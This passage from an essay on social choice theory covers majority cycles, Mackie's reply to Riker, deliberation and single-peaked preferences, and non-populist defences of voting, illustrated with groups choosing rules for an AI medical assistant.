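Early predictions that cycles would be common came from a model called the impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of those, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. With a very large number of voters, the figure rises to about 8.8 per cent. More options raise it much further, and with ten, the chance that no option beats all the others is nearly one half.

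The model produces so many cycles because it assumes that voters are, on average, evenly split between every pair of options. Chance then decides each majority, however many people vote, and nothing ensures that the majorities on three pairs are consistent with each other. A slight lean in opinion changes this. If each voter is 51 per cent likely to prefer X to Y, a majority of 101 voters will still prefer Y about 42 per cent of the time, but a majority of 100,001 voters almost never will.

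Mackie concludes that the slightest departure from the impartial culture makes cycles less likely as the number of voters grows. This is a little too strong. If opinion leans so that 51 per cent prefer X to Y, 51 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 51 per cent prefer Z to X, a larger electorate makes a cycle more likely. His claim holds if the leans fit a consistent ranking, and he gives a reason to expect that they usually will. People live in the same world and have much the same nature, so their rankings tend to be alike, especially on matters such as peace and prosperity. Discussion might bring them closer still, although Mackie doesn't want to rely on it.

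The evidence from large electorates mostly supports Mackie. He reports that cycles among mass voters are absent or trivial, citing 2006 work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues and his own review of earlier studies. In the broadest count, which Kurrild-Klitgaard summarised in 2014, Adrian Van Deemen found cycles in 9 to 10 per cent of 265 collective choices. Van Deemen thought this too many to ignore but far fewer than Riker had claimed, and he judged the evidence insufficient to say whether cycles matter in practice.

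That figure isn't a rate for votes in general, since scholars chose which decisions to study and may have picked some because they looked odd. It is also close to the 8.8 per cent expected for three options under the impartial culture assumption, which treats rankings as random. The figure would be more reassuring if most of the 265 choices involved many options, since random rankings would then have produced far more cycles.

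Riker's defenders can accept that cycles are rare. Saul Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended* (2005), says that social choice theorists claim only an "occasional problem" with democracy. If so, Mackie's evidence counts against Riker's rhetoric more than against the theory that others took from him.

Cycles do occur in large elections. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, Traian Băsescu narrowly beat Mircea Geoană in the final round. In an analysis described by Kurrild-Klitgaard, Warren D. Smith used polls that matched the candidates in pairs and found that majorities seem to have preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu. Smith put the chance of at least one cycle above 99 per cent, and the chance that there was no Condorcet winner above 95 per cent.

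Small groups are less well studied. Van Deemen found relatively little research on committees, boards, cabinets and party leaderships. Malthe Munkøe looked at how parties chose mayors after the Danish local elections of 2009, and found probable cycles in four of 97 cases. If a board of a dozen people writes the rules for an AI system, the reassuring evidence about mass electorates may not apply to it. (What people prefer an AI system to do is a separate matter, with its own evidence on cycles.)

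### Where strategic voters end up

Mackie also argues that when majorities do cycle, the cycle seldom leads to an extreme outcome. In the earlier example with two dimensions, the groups moved in three honest votes from a compromise at (15, 15) to a rule at (30, 30) that all of them liked less. Voters who looked ahead would not have ended up there. In 1980 the political scientist Nicholas Miller identified the uncovered set, a set of outcomes to which such voters might be confined.

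One option covers another if it beats that option by majority vote and also beats everything that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Suppose we add a fourth rule, W, to the medical assistant's three, which are refusal (X), warnings (Y) and clinician sign-off (Z). Under W, the AI answers with warnings but a day late, and every group ranks W just below Y.

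1. Everyone prefers Y to W, so Y beats W.
2. The only option W beats is Z, with the votes of G1 and G2.
3. Y beats Z too, so Y covers W.

Nothing covers X, Y or Z, so those three make up the uncovered set.

An official could still get W adopted if everyone voted honestly. X beats Y in the first vote, Z beats X in the second, and W beats Z in the third. But if the groups know this order in advance, they can see in the second vote that choosing Z will lead to W. G3 prefers Z to X but X to W, so it joins G1 in voting for X, which then beats W. The rule at (30, 30) fails for a similar reason. All three groups prefer (15, 15) to it, so (15, 15) beats it and everything it beats.

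Mackie therefore calls strategic voting a boon. He draws on William Bianco and colleagues, who worked out in 2004 how to estimate the uncovered set when policies vary on two dimensions. They found that the set for the US House of Representatives is a fairly small region at or near the centre of members' positions. Miller later showed that if voters cluster towards the middle on each dimension, the set shrinks as they become more numerous and varied, once there are more than about nine of them. With 435 voters, the size of the House, it is practically a single point.

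In 2006 Bianco and colleagues applied the idea to earlier laboratory experiments, in which researchers had assigned each participant an ideal point and paid them more the closer the group's decision came to it. The uncovered set contained about 93 per cent of the outcomes. This is slightly less impressive because in some of the experiments the ideal points lay roughly on a circle with nobody in the middle, which makes the set large and outcomes more likely to fall inside it. However, outcomes tended to fall nearer the centre of the set than its edge, and Bianco and colleagues could not fully explain why.

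All this requires voters to foresee what the others will do. The worst situation is when the official who sets the agenda knows everyone's preferences and the voters don't, as in the flying club. Even with perfect foresight, the uncovered set doesn't solve the original medical problem, because it contains all three rules.

Mackie admits that the set is likely to be larger for a legislature, particularly a polarised one, than for the voters who elected it. It is largest when people are dividing a fixed sum. Suppose three parties must split 100, and start with 50, 50 and 0. The third can offer the first a split of 60, 0 and 40. The second can then offer the third a split of 0, 45 and 55, and the first can win back the second by proposing a return to 50, 50 and 0. A majority supports each change. Mackie replies that some legislatures settle such disputes by giving everyone a share, perhaps because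 members care about fairness. A vote on who should pay for the clinicians who check the AI's medical advice would be a dispute of this kind.

### Whether different methods agree

Mackie claims that all reasonable voting methods usually pick the same winner. If so, it matters much less that nobody can prove which method is right. In *Is Democracy Impossible?* (2001), he argues that real voters' rankings are at least mildly correlated, and that reasonable methods then tend to converge. He later cites Regenwetter and colleagues for the same conclusion.

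Plurality rule is a recurring exception. In a study reported by Kurrild-Klitgaard, Nicholas Miller used surveys from English elections between 1992 and 2010 to simulate three methods. Plurality rule failed to pick the Condorcet winner in roughly a quarter of cases. The alternative vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots, picked the Condorcet winner almost every time, as did a variant that eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman compared 14 methods on simulated elections and also found plurality among the three worst.

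There is decent evidence that voting methods that use more of each voter's ranking usually agree in large elections. Riker's spacecraft example, in which five methods produced three different winners, shows that the choice of method can change the result in a small group.

### The dispute over Arrow's independence condition

None of this history answers Riker's claim that no popular will exists. Mackie responds to that claim by attacking Arrow's independence condition, which requires that the collective ranking of two options not depend on opinions about a third. Dowding finds this argument much less convincing than Mackie's history.

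Mackie says that many people accepted Arrow's condition because they confused it with a more appealing one, called contraction consistency. Under contraction consistency, someone who chooses beer from a menu of beer, coffee and water should still choose beer if the water runs out. This concerns one person's choices from different menus, whereas Arrow's condition concerns a group's ranking when people's opinions change.

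Mackie doubts that even contraction consistency is always rational. He imagines someone who prefers cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, because disarmament would mean surrender. If hot war became impossible, she might prefer disarmament to cold war. Dowding replies that disarmament no longer means surrender once nobody can attack, so she is choosing between different options. He thinks we can make sense of what people do only by assuming this kind of consistency. Dowding may well be right, but he accepts that Arrow's theorem needs the stronger condition, so his reply does little to defend Arrow.

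The drinks reception tests Arrow's independence condition more directly. In the original version, the five members of the business school rank beer first and coffee second, and four lawyers rank coffee first and beer second. Then the lawyers are replaced by four teetotal theologians, who also rank coffee first but put beer last. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four in both cases, so independence requires the group to rank the two drinks in the same order each time. The Borda count picks beer by 41 points to 40 when the lawyers come, but coffee when the theologians do. Mackie thinks the organiser should take account of the difference between the lawyers' and theologians' rankings. He also cites experiments by Todd Davies and colleagues in which almost all participants rejected Arrow's condition.

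Dowding sympathises with the theologians but denies that this sympathy supports the Borda count. On the longer drinks list, beer wins again and the theologians are left with nothing to drink. He also doesn't think the sympathy is simply a matter of strength of feeling, because most people would still side with the theologians even if the business school consisted of alcoholics who craved beer more than the theologians dreaded it. His solution is to give the theologians a right to a soft drink, whatever the vote.

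Dowding argues well against treating Borda points as a measure of how much people care. His argument supports independence less well, since someone could accept all of it and still think that a group should consider who ranks beer last. But even if Mackie can reject independence, he still needs a reason to think that the method he then adopts reveals the popular will. The fact that methods usually agree doesn't give him a reason in the cases where they disagree.

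## Dryzek and List's reply that deliberation makes voting meaningful

Even if cycles are rare, a group that has one still needs a way out of it. The political theorist John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List thought discussion could provide one. An impossibility theorem shows that certain conditions cannot all hold together, so a meaningful vote may be possible if one of them is relaxed. Dryzek and List (2003) argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that discussion before a vote can relax these conditions. They therefore saw social choice theory as giving democracies a reason to deliberate.

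The political theorist David Miller (1992) had already made a version of this argument. He contrasted adding up people's existing preferences with open discussion that aims at an agreed judgement. He thought a vote after such discussion was less vulnerable to strategic voting and to the arbitrary choice of a voting method.

### Four conditions that discussion might loosen

Deliberation may encourage honest voting. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that under nearly every voting rule, people can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, but not that they will submit one. Somebody who has spent a weekend explaining why clinician sign-off matters may be reluctant to vote as if it didn't, especially if the other participants can see the ballot.

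This may only move the dishonesty to an earlier stage. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) describes a theorem of his that treats deliberation as a function from everyone's rankings before the discussion to their rankings afterwards. The function must accept any initial rankings, return consistent ones, preserve unanimity, and let each person's initial ranking make some difference to their final one. Each person's final ranking of any two options must also depend only on how the group initially ranked those two. With three or more options, these requirements are met only if nobody ever changes their mind. List thinks the requirement about pairs is too strict, because what people learn about a third option can reasonably affect how they compare the other two. But without that requirement, people may gain by misstating their views during the discussion.

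Most of the later debate concerns Arrow's requirement that a voting rule work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. If discussion makes the combinations that cause problems unlikely, a rule that fails only on those may be good enough.

**Independence.** When a voting rule violates Arrow's independence condition, people can manipulate the vote by adding options, as the caterer did with the drinks list. Such a rule is less risky if participants agree beforehand on which options are worth considering and on limits to adding new ones.

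In a discussion, people explain how much they care and why. That information might make it possible to compare how strongly different people feel, and so to use methods that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover.

In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, the economist Jonathan Aldred (2004) agreed that much of the supposed conflict between the two fields was illusory, but he questioned how Dryzek and List had used two of Arrow's conditions, independence and the one about the range of preferences. Dryzek and List (2004), replying under the same title, admitted that their discussion of independence had been ambiguous.

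### Agreeing about what is at issue

Discussion would get rid of cycles if it led everyone to the same ranking, but it rarely does. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, proposed a more modest aim than agreement in substance, which is wanting the same thing. People can instead agree at what he calls a meta-level, by seeing the choice as a trade-off along the same dimension, even if they want different points on it.

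List breaks the process into three steps. The participants settle on a dimension, they agree where each option lies on it, and then each person picks a favourite point and forms single-peaked preferences around it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of choosing an energy source. People might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that gas is cleaner but more expensive, and that wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Somebody who cares most about the environment would then rank wind, gas, coal, and somebody who cares most about cost would reverse the order, so neither would put gas last.

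The medical example shows what this could achieve. One natural dimension is how much each rule restricts the patient's access to the AI's advice, with refusal (X) at one end, clinician sign-off (Z) in the middle and warnings (Y) at the other end. G2 ranks the rules Y, Z, X and G3 ranks them Z, X, Y, so both already fit this dimension. G1 doesn't, because it ranks them X, Y, Z, with both ends above the middle. G1 ranked sign-off last because it thought a hurried signature makes bad advice look safe.

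Suppose the discussion persuades G1 that clinicians would check the advice properly, so G1 changes its ranking to X, Z, Y. Sign-off then beats refusal with the votes of G2 and G3, and beats warnings with the votes of G1 and G3. This removes the cycle, even though each group still has a different favourite.

If each group has 100 people, only 51 members of G1 have to change for sign-off to become the Condorcet winner. About 84 per cent of all voters then fit the dimension. List cites studies from around 1970 which found that consistent majorities are likely when 75 per cent of voters, or even fewer, fit. The medical example needs a higher share because its groups are so evenly balanced.

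### Why one dimension guarantees a winner

Suppose five people with single-peaked preferences must decide what share of the AI's answers a clinician should approve. Their favourite figures are 0, 10, 40, 70 and 100 per cent, so the median is 40 per cent.

1. Put 40 against any higher figure, such as 60. The people who favour 0, 10 and 40 all prefer 40, because 60 lies further from their favourite in the same direction.
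2. Put 40 against any lower figure. The people who favour 40, 70 and 100 all prefer 40, for the same reason.
3. So 40 has at least three votes out of five against every rival.

The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. With an odd number of voters, there is always a middle voter, who forms a majority together with everyone on one side. With an even number, the two middle voters may want different things, and their favourites can tie.

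Single-peaked preferences also discourage strategic voting. If the group adopts the middle figure, the person who wants 70 gains nothing by asking for 100, since the middle figure stays at 40. Asking for less than 40 would only move the result further from 70. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that voters can never gain by misstating their preferences under this kind of rule. According to List and colleagues, later researchers found opportunities for manipulation only where people's preferences are not single-peaked.

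### Two dimensions

The guarantee fails when people care about two things at once, as the groups did in the earlier vote on how detailed the medical advice should be and how strictly clinicians should review it.

As List describes it, Miller suggested having people rank the options on each dimension separately. The groups' ideals were (10, 10), (30, 10) and (10, 30), so the median is 10 on each dimension, and two separate votes would produce (10, 10), which is G1's ideal. But G2 and G3, who make up two thirds of the people, would vote to replace it with (20, 20), because that rule is 14.1 from each of their ideals, while (10, 10) is 20 away.

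Sometimes a group can't separate the dimensions because the options come as packages. Suppose everyone ranks the packages on each dimension, and the rankings are single-peaked within each. List proves in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* that any method that respects unanimity and satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition must then let one dimension dominate, with the others serving at most as tie-breakers. This would be acceptable if everyone agreed that, say, patient safety came before access. But people often disagree about such priorities, and List concedes that when they do, no ranking of the dimensions will satisfy everyone.

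### What happened in the deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. In a deliberative poll, researchers first interview a random sample of the public. The participants receive balanced briefing materials and spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning panels of experts and policy makers, then answer the same questions again. Samples ranged from 132 to 343 people.

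List and colleagues measured how close a group came to single-peaked preferences by finding the ordering of the options that fitted the most people and taking the share of people it fitted. A score of 1 means that it fits everybody. If nobody is indifferent between options, the score can't fall to zero, because some ordering always fits at least some people. The minimum is then two thirds for three options and one third for four. The original medical example scores two thirds, the lowest possible score for three options.

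The average rise across the thirteen issues was 0.101, but it varied with how much public attention each issue had already received. For ten of the issues, List and colleagues also split the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change | Better-informed participants | Less-informed participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
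| Low (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (British monarchy, Australian republic, New Haven airport) | 3 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the rise. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on revenue sharing came during the session on that subject.

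Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so people were not simply converging on the same favourite. List and colleagues wrote that the more the participants disagreed, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

Riker had already accepted that majorities would be consistent if discussion gave voters a common view of the political dimension, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being in the news, which seems right. A detailed question about clinician sign-off is probably more like Texas electricity policy than the future of the monarchy.

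Two features of their results make the finding less useful as an answer to Riker. First, all thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated, so the polls include no case in which discussion ended a cycle at the top of the ranking. Preferences did move in a direction that makes cycles less likely.

Second, the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. Before the Australian poll, 170 people most wanted a directly elected president and 69 most wanted one appointed by parliament. Afterwards the numbers were 67 and 209. The participants may have changed their minds because they had learned more, since their average score on factual questions rose from 52 to 76 per cent. But a sceptic could say that the result now depends on who wrote the briefing and chose the experts, rather than on who set the agenda.

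### Objections to the three steps

Aldred objected that many issues don't reduce to one dimension. List answers that majorities can be consistent under weaker conditions. One of these, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1966, requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The original medical example doesn't meet even this condition, because each rule comes first for one group, second for another and last for the third.

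The weaker conditions make consistent majorities easier to reach, but they weaken the case for discussion. It is easy to see how talking might lead people to a common dimension, but much harder to see why it would lead them all to avoid ranking a particular option second. List admits that the literature has concentrated on single-peaked preferences partly for this reason.

Aldred also suggested that participants might just copy the rankings of politicians they trust. If so, their preferences could become single-peaked without much thought about the issue. List and colleagues point out that better-informed participants' preferences moved more than those of the less-informed on all ten issues. This is decent evidence against mere copying, though the better-informed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

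A more basic objection is that agreeing on a dimension may be nearly as hard as agreeing on what to do. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) examines what the three steps require. People must agree on what the dimension means and where every option falls on it. If the dimension is health or autonomy, they may use the same word to mean different things. The dispute over what counts as harm from a chatbot would then become a dispute about where to place each rule. The two ends of the dimension must also rest on considerations that exclude each other. Otherwise somebody could accept both and judge options by how well they balance the two, which introduces another dimension.

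This is a serious problem for the full three-step process but less of one for the polls, where preferences often became more single-peaked without coming close to complete agreement.

Even people who agree on the dimension may not have single-peaked preferences. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, imagine friends in Munich choosing between a Japanese restaurant, a Bavarian one and a Japanese-Bavarian one. They all agree that the question is how exotic the food should be. One of them likes both cuisines but dislikes the mixture, so she ranks the middle option last. List could reply that she is judging the restaurants on something else, such as how unusual the combination is. Roy and Abou Zeid answer that she may be considering only the agreed reasons and weighing them in her own way. G1's original ranking had the same form and was not irrational.

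### When discussion creates a cycle

Discussion can also make things worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members announce their rankings and adjust them in response to what they hear. Discussion generally moved the groups towards a looser version of single-peaked preferences that allows tied favourites. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to produce inconsistent group preferences.

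Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, explains how the model works. People speak in turn, and after each announcement every listener picks the ranking that minimises

*b* × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from speaker's ranking)²

where *b* is the listener's bias. One way to measure distance is to count the pairs of options on which two rankings disagree.

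This can go wrong. Suppose Ann ranks the medical rules X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks them Z, Y, X. Nobody puts Y last, so their preferences are single-peaked, and Y beats both X and Z. All three have a bias of 0.8, and Ann speaks first.

- Ben disagrees with Ann on two pairs. Keeping his ranking scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Giving way on one pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so he doesn't move.
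- Cara disagrees with Ann on all three pairs. Keeping her ranking scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Giving way on one pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so she moves.

Cara can give way on Y and Z, in which case Y still wins, or she can give way on X and Y, which scores the same. If she chooses X and Y, her ranking becomes Z, X, Y, and the group now has the majority cycle from the medical example. Each person disagrees with each of the others on exactly two pairs, so nobody will change their ranking again, however long they talk. With a bias below 0.75, they would keep adjusting and might end the cycle.

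An earlier simulation, in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), points to the same sensitivity. The simulated people influenced each other only if their rankings were already close enough. Discussion made cycles much less likely, but only when the threshold for closeness was within a certain range.

Neither simulation really tests Dryzek and List's mechanism. Sahrani points out that the people in Rafiee Rad and Roy's model only announce rankings and never discuss what the choice is about. He built a model in which people also exchange views on where candidates stand on several policy dimensions. Each person repeatedly averages other people's opinions with their own, giving more weight to those they trust. Sahrani calibrated the model with data from America in One Room, a large US deliberative experiment. When he added agreement about the dimensions, cycles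 became less common and preferences more single-peaked.

This supports the claim that such agreement helps once people reach it, but not that they will reach it, because Sahrani built the agreement into the simulation. He also found that the model matched the data better when trust depended on what he calls ego than when it depended on knowledge, which counts slightly against the hope that the best-informed people will do most of the persuading.

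### What remains after a good discussion

Mackie is sympathetic to deliberation but doesn't think it answers Riker. He says that it is an empirical question whether discussion reduces cycles, that the effect may be too small, and that other mechanisms may work as well or better. He also thinks that discussing a pending decision seldom changes anyone's mind, and that persuasion mostly works slowly and indirectly. The polls are fairly good evidence that discussion does change minds, at least for people who spend a weekend discussing an issue. List acknowledges that we don't know whether the effect would carry over to a whole electorate.

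A harder problem is that single-peaked preferences don't settle which voting method to use. In Mackie's example of 100 voters, nobody ranks B last, so the preferences are perfectly single-peaked, yet pairwise voting elects A and the Borda count elects B. List and colleagues describe the middle voter's choice as an attractive compromise, but here that choice is A, which 49 voters rank last. Riker could therefore still claim that no unique popular will exists, even after a completely successful discussion.

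Miller suggested that a deliberating group could vary the decision rule to suit the issue, which might help. For medical advice, for instance, the participants might agree that avoiding anyone's worst outcome matters more than satisfying a narrow majority. If they can't agree on this, they still have to choose a method without an agreed reason for it.

Dryzek and List's reply matters for the choice between voting and bargaining even if it doesn't restore the popular will. If it works even partly, the remedy for an arbitrary vote is a good discussion beforehand, and arbitrariness alone is no reason to stop voting. A developer who wanted a fair vote on the medical assistant would then have to choose very carefully who attends the discussion, who writes the briefing and which experts speak.

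## Defences of democracy that do not rest on a popular will

Even if no vote on the medical assistant could reveal a popular will, the winning rule might still have authority, meaning that the people who opposed it have a reason to follow it. Riker himself still believed in elections, and several theorists who grant much of his case think votes are worth having, or even binding, for reasons that don't depend on a popular will.

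### Removing bad officials

Riker called his view liberalism. He thought elections need only let voters remove officials. The officials' policies don't have to match anything the people want, and voters don't have to agree on why they are removing someone. In a phrase that Ingham quotes, Riker described democracy as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Dowding explains that the veto is meant to protect liberty. Riker feared oppressive and inefficient government, and expected officials who might lose their jobs to avoid both.

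The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn questioned whether this could work in *Democracy and social choice* (1986). If election results are arbitrary, officials may lose office no matter how well they behave, so it is unclear how elections could discipline them. Mackie later raised the same objection.

Dowding replies that Riker needs only a positive correlation between bad conduct and removal from office. Suppose corrupt officials lose six elections in ten and honest ones lose four. Taking bribes then lowers an official's chance of another term by 20 percentage points. An official who cares only about money, and values another term at £100,000, would turn down any bribe worth less than £20,000. If both kinds of official lost half the time, elections would not deter bribe-taking. Majority cycles need not destroy the correlation, because an official who faces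 shifting majorities still has to please some voters.

This is a good answer, but it requires more than Riker did, since he required only that removal be possible. Ingham imagines an election in which the incumbent leaves only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Removal is possible under that rule, yet the incumbent could safely ignore everybody. A defender of Riker therefore has to claim that voters respond to how officials behave. Mackie takes any such correlation to support populism, but Dowding doesn't see why. Dowding seems right, because people who disagree about all three medical rules may still all dislike an official who takes money from the assistant's manufacturer.

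Ingham's other example is harder to answer. Only members of a privileged class stand for office, and they all sincerely hold the same views on policy, which the rest of the population rejects. Any majority can remove any official, but the replacement will have the same views. This system still counts as democratic under Riker's test, however unpopular its policies are. Riker could consistently say that he never promised voters control over policy, but then his defence explains only why a country should hold elections, not why G1 should accept a medical rule it dislikes.

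Riker's own remedies were constitutional, and he drew no conclusion in favour of a bargaining formula. In a 2021 review for the Cato Institute, the economist Pierre Lemieux writes that Riker relied on elections, two-chamber legislatures, decentralisation and, to a lesser extent, independent courts to restrain governments. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), Riker wrote that the main defence against populism was "the maintenance of the constitutional limitations inherited from eighteenth-century Whiggery". With Barry Weingast, he argued that unstable majorities justify stricter judicial review of legislation. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* disputes this on the grounds that stable and unstable majorities don't correspond to constitutional and unconstitutional laws.

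### Votes as evidence

Joshua Cohen replied to Riker in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), Cohen allowed that Riker might be right about a purely procedural account of the general will, on which it is whatever the voting procedure produces, but he could think of no theorist who held that account. He proposed instead an independent standard of what a community ought to do, which is the result of an ideal procedure of deliberation or collective choice. Real votes are imperfect evidence of what that standard requires. Coleman and Ferejohn defended a similar position.

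If votes are evidence, a majority cycle is much less alarming. Suppose 100 people judge which of the three medical rules would do patients the least harm:

| People | Judged best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | X | Y | Z |
| 25 | Y | Z | X |
| 35 | Z | X | Y |

Of 100 voters, 75 put X above Y, 65 put Y above Z, and 60 put Z above X. These majorities can't all be right, and the smallest is the most likely to be wrong. In 1988 the mathematician Peyton Young worked out how to handle such cases when voters judge independently and do better than chance. His method, now called the Kemeny-Young rule, chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Ranking X first, then Y, then Z agrees with 75 + 65 + 40 = 180 of the 300 comparisons. The next best ranking, Z then X then Y, agrees with 170. The Borda count also puts X first, with 115 points to 95 for Z and 90 for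 Y. Mackie reports that both methods are very good at finding the truth under Young's conditions, and that List and Robert Goodin found even plurality rule fairly good at it.

This partly answers Riker's complaint that different methods produce different winners. Slightly different readings from two thermometers do not show that there is no temperature.

The quality of the evidence depends on the voters' judgement, however. If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Cohen replies, in Mackie's summary, that voters' competence depends partly on public institutions. Mackie adds that independent judgement depends on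 such things as public education and whether a few owners control the media.

Mackie also objects that the epistemic view is not enough on its own to refute Riker. If agenda control and strategic voting were as common as Riker believed, votes would be poor evidence of what voters think, and therefore of what is right. The view depends on Mackie's historical case, or something like it, being true.

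It also needs a question with a right answer. The perfectly balanced rankings in the original medical example would favour no rule even if everyone were judging the same facts. Coleman and Ferejohn accept that some decisions may have no correct answer. They think that in those cases it matters only that people agree on some convention for deciding.

Even a majority that is probably right may struggle to explain why the minority should obey it, because the minority thinks the majority is wrong. Mackie points out that letting whoever is correct decide can't solve this, since people disagree about who that is. He draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who held that a community should choose the most accurate of the procedures that are fair. Similarly, criminal trials should treat suspects equally, and among trials that do, the best kind is the one that most reliably separates the guilty from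 the innocent. Choosing a procedure this way gives the losers a reason to comply, but much of that reason now comes from the procedure's fairness rather than its accuracy.

### Shifting majorities

Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that political scientists were recommending two incompatible kinds of stability. Pluralists thought democracies last longer when people's loyalties cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are allies on the next. But social choice theorists associate such varied preferences with majority cycles. Miller suggested that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable, because losers have a reason to stay loyal if they can hope to win later, perhaps on the same question.

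In the working paper *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), Miller made part of this connection precise. A voter is a permanent loser if, for every pair of options, the majority prefers the one she likes less.

1. If there is a permanent loser, the majority's ranking is her own ranking upside down.
2. Her ranking is consistent, so the majority's ranking must be consistent too.
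3. So if majorities cycle, nobody is a permanent loser.

In the medical example, each group is on the winning side in two of the three comparisons. Now suppose that 60 people rank the rules X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Z, Y, X. The majority's preferences are consistent, and the 40 lose every comparison. They seem to have no more reason to find the result binding than a member of G1 would have to find a vote in a cycle binding.

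The economist James Buchanan made a related point in 1954. Lemieux reports Buchanan's view that a society is not a person, so there is no reason to expect its choices to be consistent. He also preferred a succession of temporary majorities to a single majority that could exploit the same minority indefinitely.

Mackie poses a dilemma for Miller. If cycles can lead to any decision, then every minority has a chance of winning, but the arbitrary and sometimes extreme results would cause more discontent than the hope of winning could relieve. If strategic voters confine decisions to the uncovered set, which usually lies near the centre of opinion, then extreme minorities have almost no chance of winning. Mackie adds that coalitions can change without any cycle. He imagines five voters whose ideal policies are arranged like the five dots on a die. The middle voter can form a majority with any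 two of the others, which makes six possible coalitions, and each would choose the middle voter's ideal policy.

The dilemma is a strong objection to promising extreme minorities that their turn will come. It is weaker in the medical case, where each rule is the favourite of a third of the population and all three are in the uncovered set. The more serious problem there is that G1, which wins two comparisons out of three, could still live under Z, its last choice, for years. The hope of winning later gives G1 a reason for loyalty only if somebody will reopen the question. If engineers have built Z into a system and proved that the system obeys it, changing the rule may be expensive, and G1 would have less reason to be patient.

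### Control by several majorities at once

Ingham thinks Riker's argument supports nearly the opposite of what Riker thought it did. Riker distrusted proposals for citizens to decide policies directly and wanted to limit most citizens to choosing officials. Yet even if there is no popular will, it is fairly easy to explain how citizens control a policy they vote on themselves. Explaining how they control it through officials requires addressing whether the officials do what citizens want, and Riker hoped to eliminate that sort of talk.

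Ingham compares this to a taxi ride. The passenger determines the destination if the driver would take her wherever she wanted to go. If she has no consistent wishes, it is unclear what her control consists of. A driver with inconsistent wishes might go round in circles, but he would still control the car.

Citizens who vote on policies are in the driver's position. If a rule needs majority approval, any majority can block it, whatever its members prefer. If citizens can also propose rules, any majority can enact one. G1 and G3 could adopt X by voting for it together, G1 and G2 could adopt Y, and G2 and G3 could adopt Z. All three pairs have this power at once, although only one rule can be in force. Each group belongs to two of these majorities and has to choose which one to act with, but a majority cycle doesn't take away any of their power.

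In *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019), Ingham built a general theory of popular control on this idea. Several overlapping majorities can have control at once, and nobody has to decide which of them is "the people".

This control is easy to lose. If a regulator alone decides which rules go on the ballot, G2 and G3 can reject Y but can't get Z.

Control may also be worth very little to the people who have it. In the earlier example with two dimensions, a majority chose each of three changes, and every group ended up worse off than it began. Ingham admits that the paradoxes may make this kind of control less attractive. He tentatively replies that an equal share of control may be valuable in itself, and that even someone with contradictory wishes would do better to keep control than give it to someone whose interests conflict with hers. That is persuasive if the alternative is to let a developer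 decide. It is less persuasive if the alternative is a formula, which has no interests, though whoever chooses the formula and supplies its numbers may have many interests of their own.

### Reasons that fit a principle

John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn accept the impossibility theorems and build a theory of legitimacy around them in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014). They argue that a decision is legitimate if the procedure that produced it can provide reasons that fit a stated principle, even when no option is best. They think such reasons can always be found for at least one option, but not for every option.

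The medical assistant shows how this might work. The principle is that a majority's preference between two rules is a reason to choose the one it prefers, and the options include W, the rule under which the AI answers with warnings but a day late. A regulator who adopts Y can point out that most people prefer it to Z. Supporters of X will object that most people prefer X to Y. The regulator can answer that X loses to Z, which loses to Y. A regulator who adopted W could also say that W beats Z, but would have no answer to supporters of Y, because Y beats Z as well and everyone prefers Y to W.

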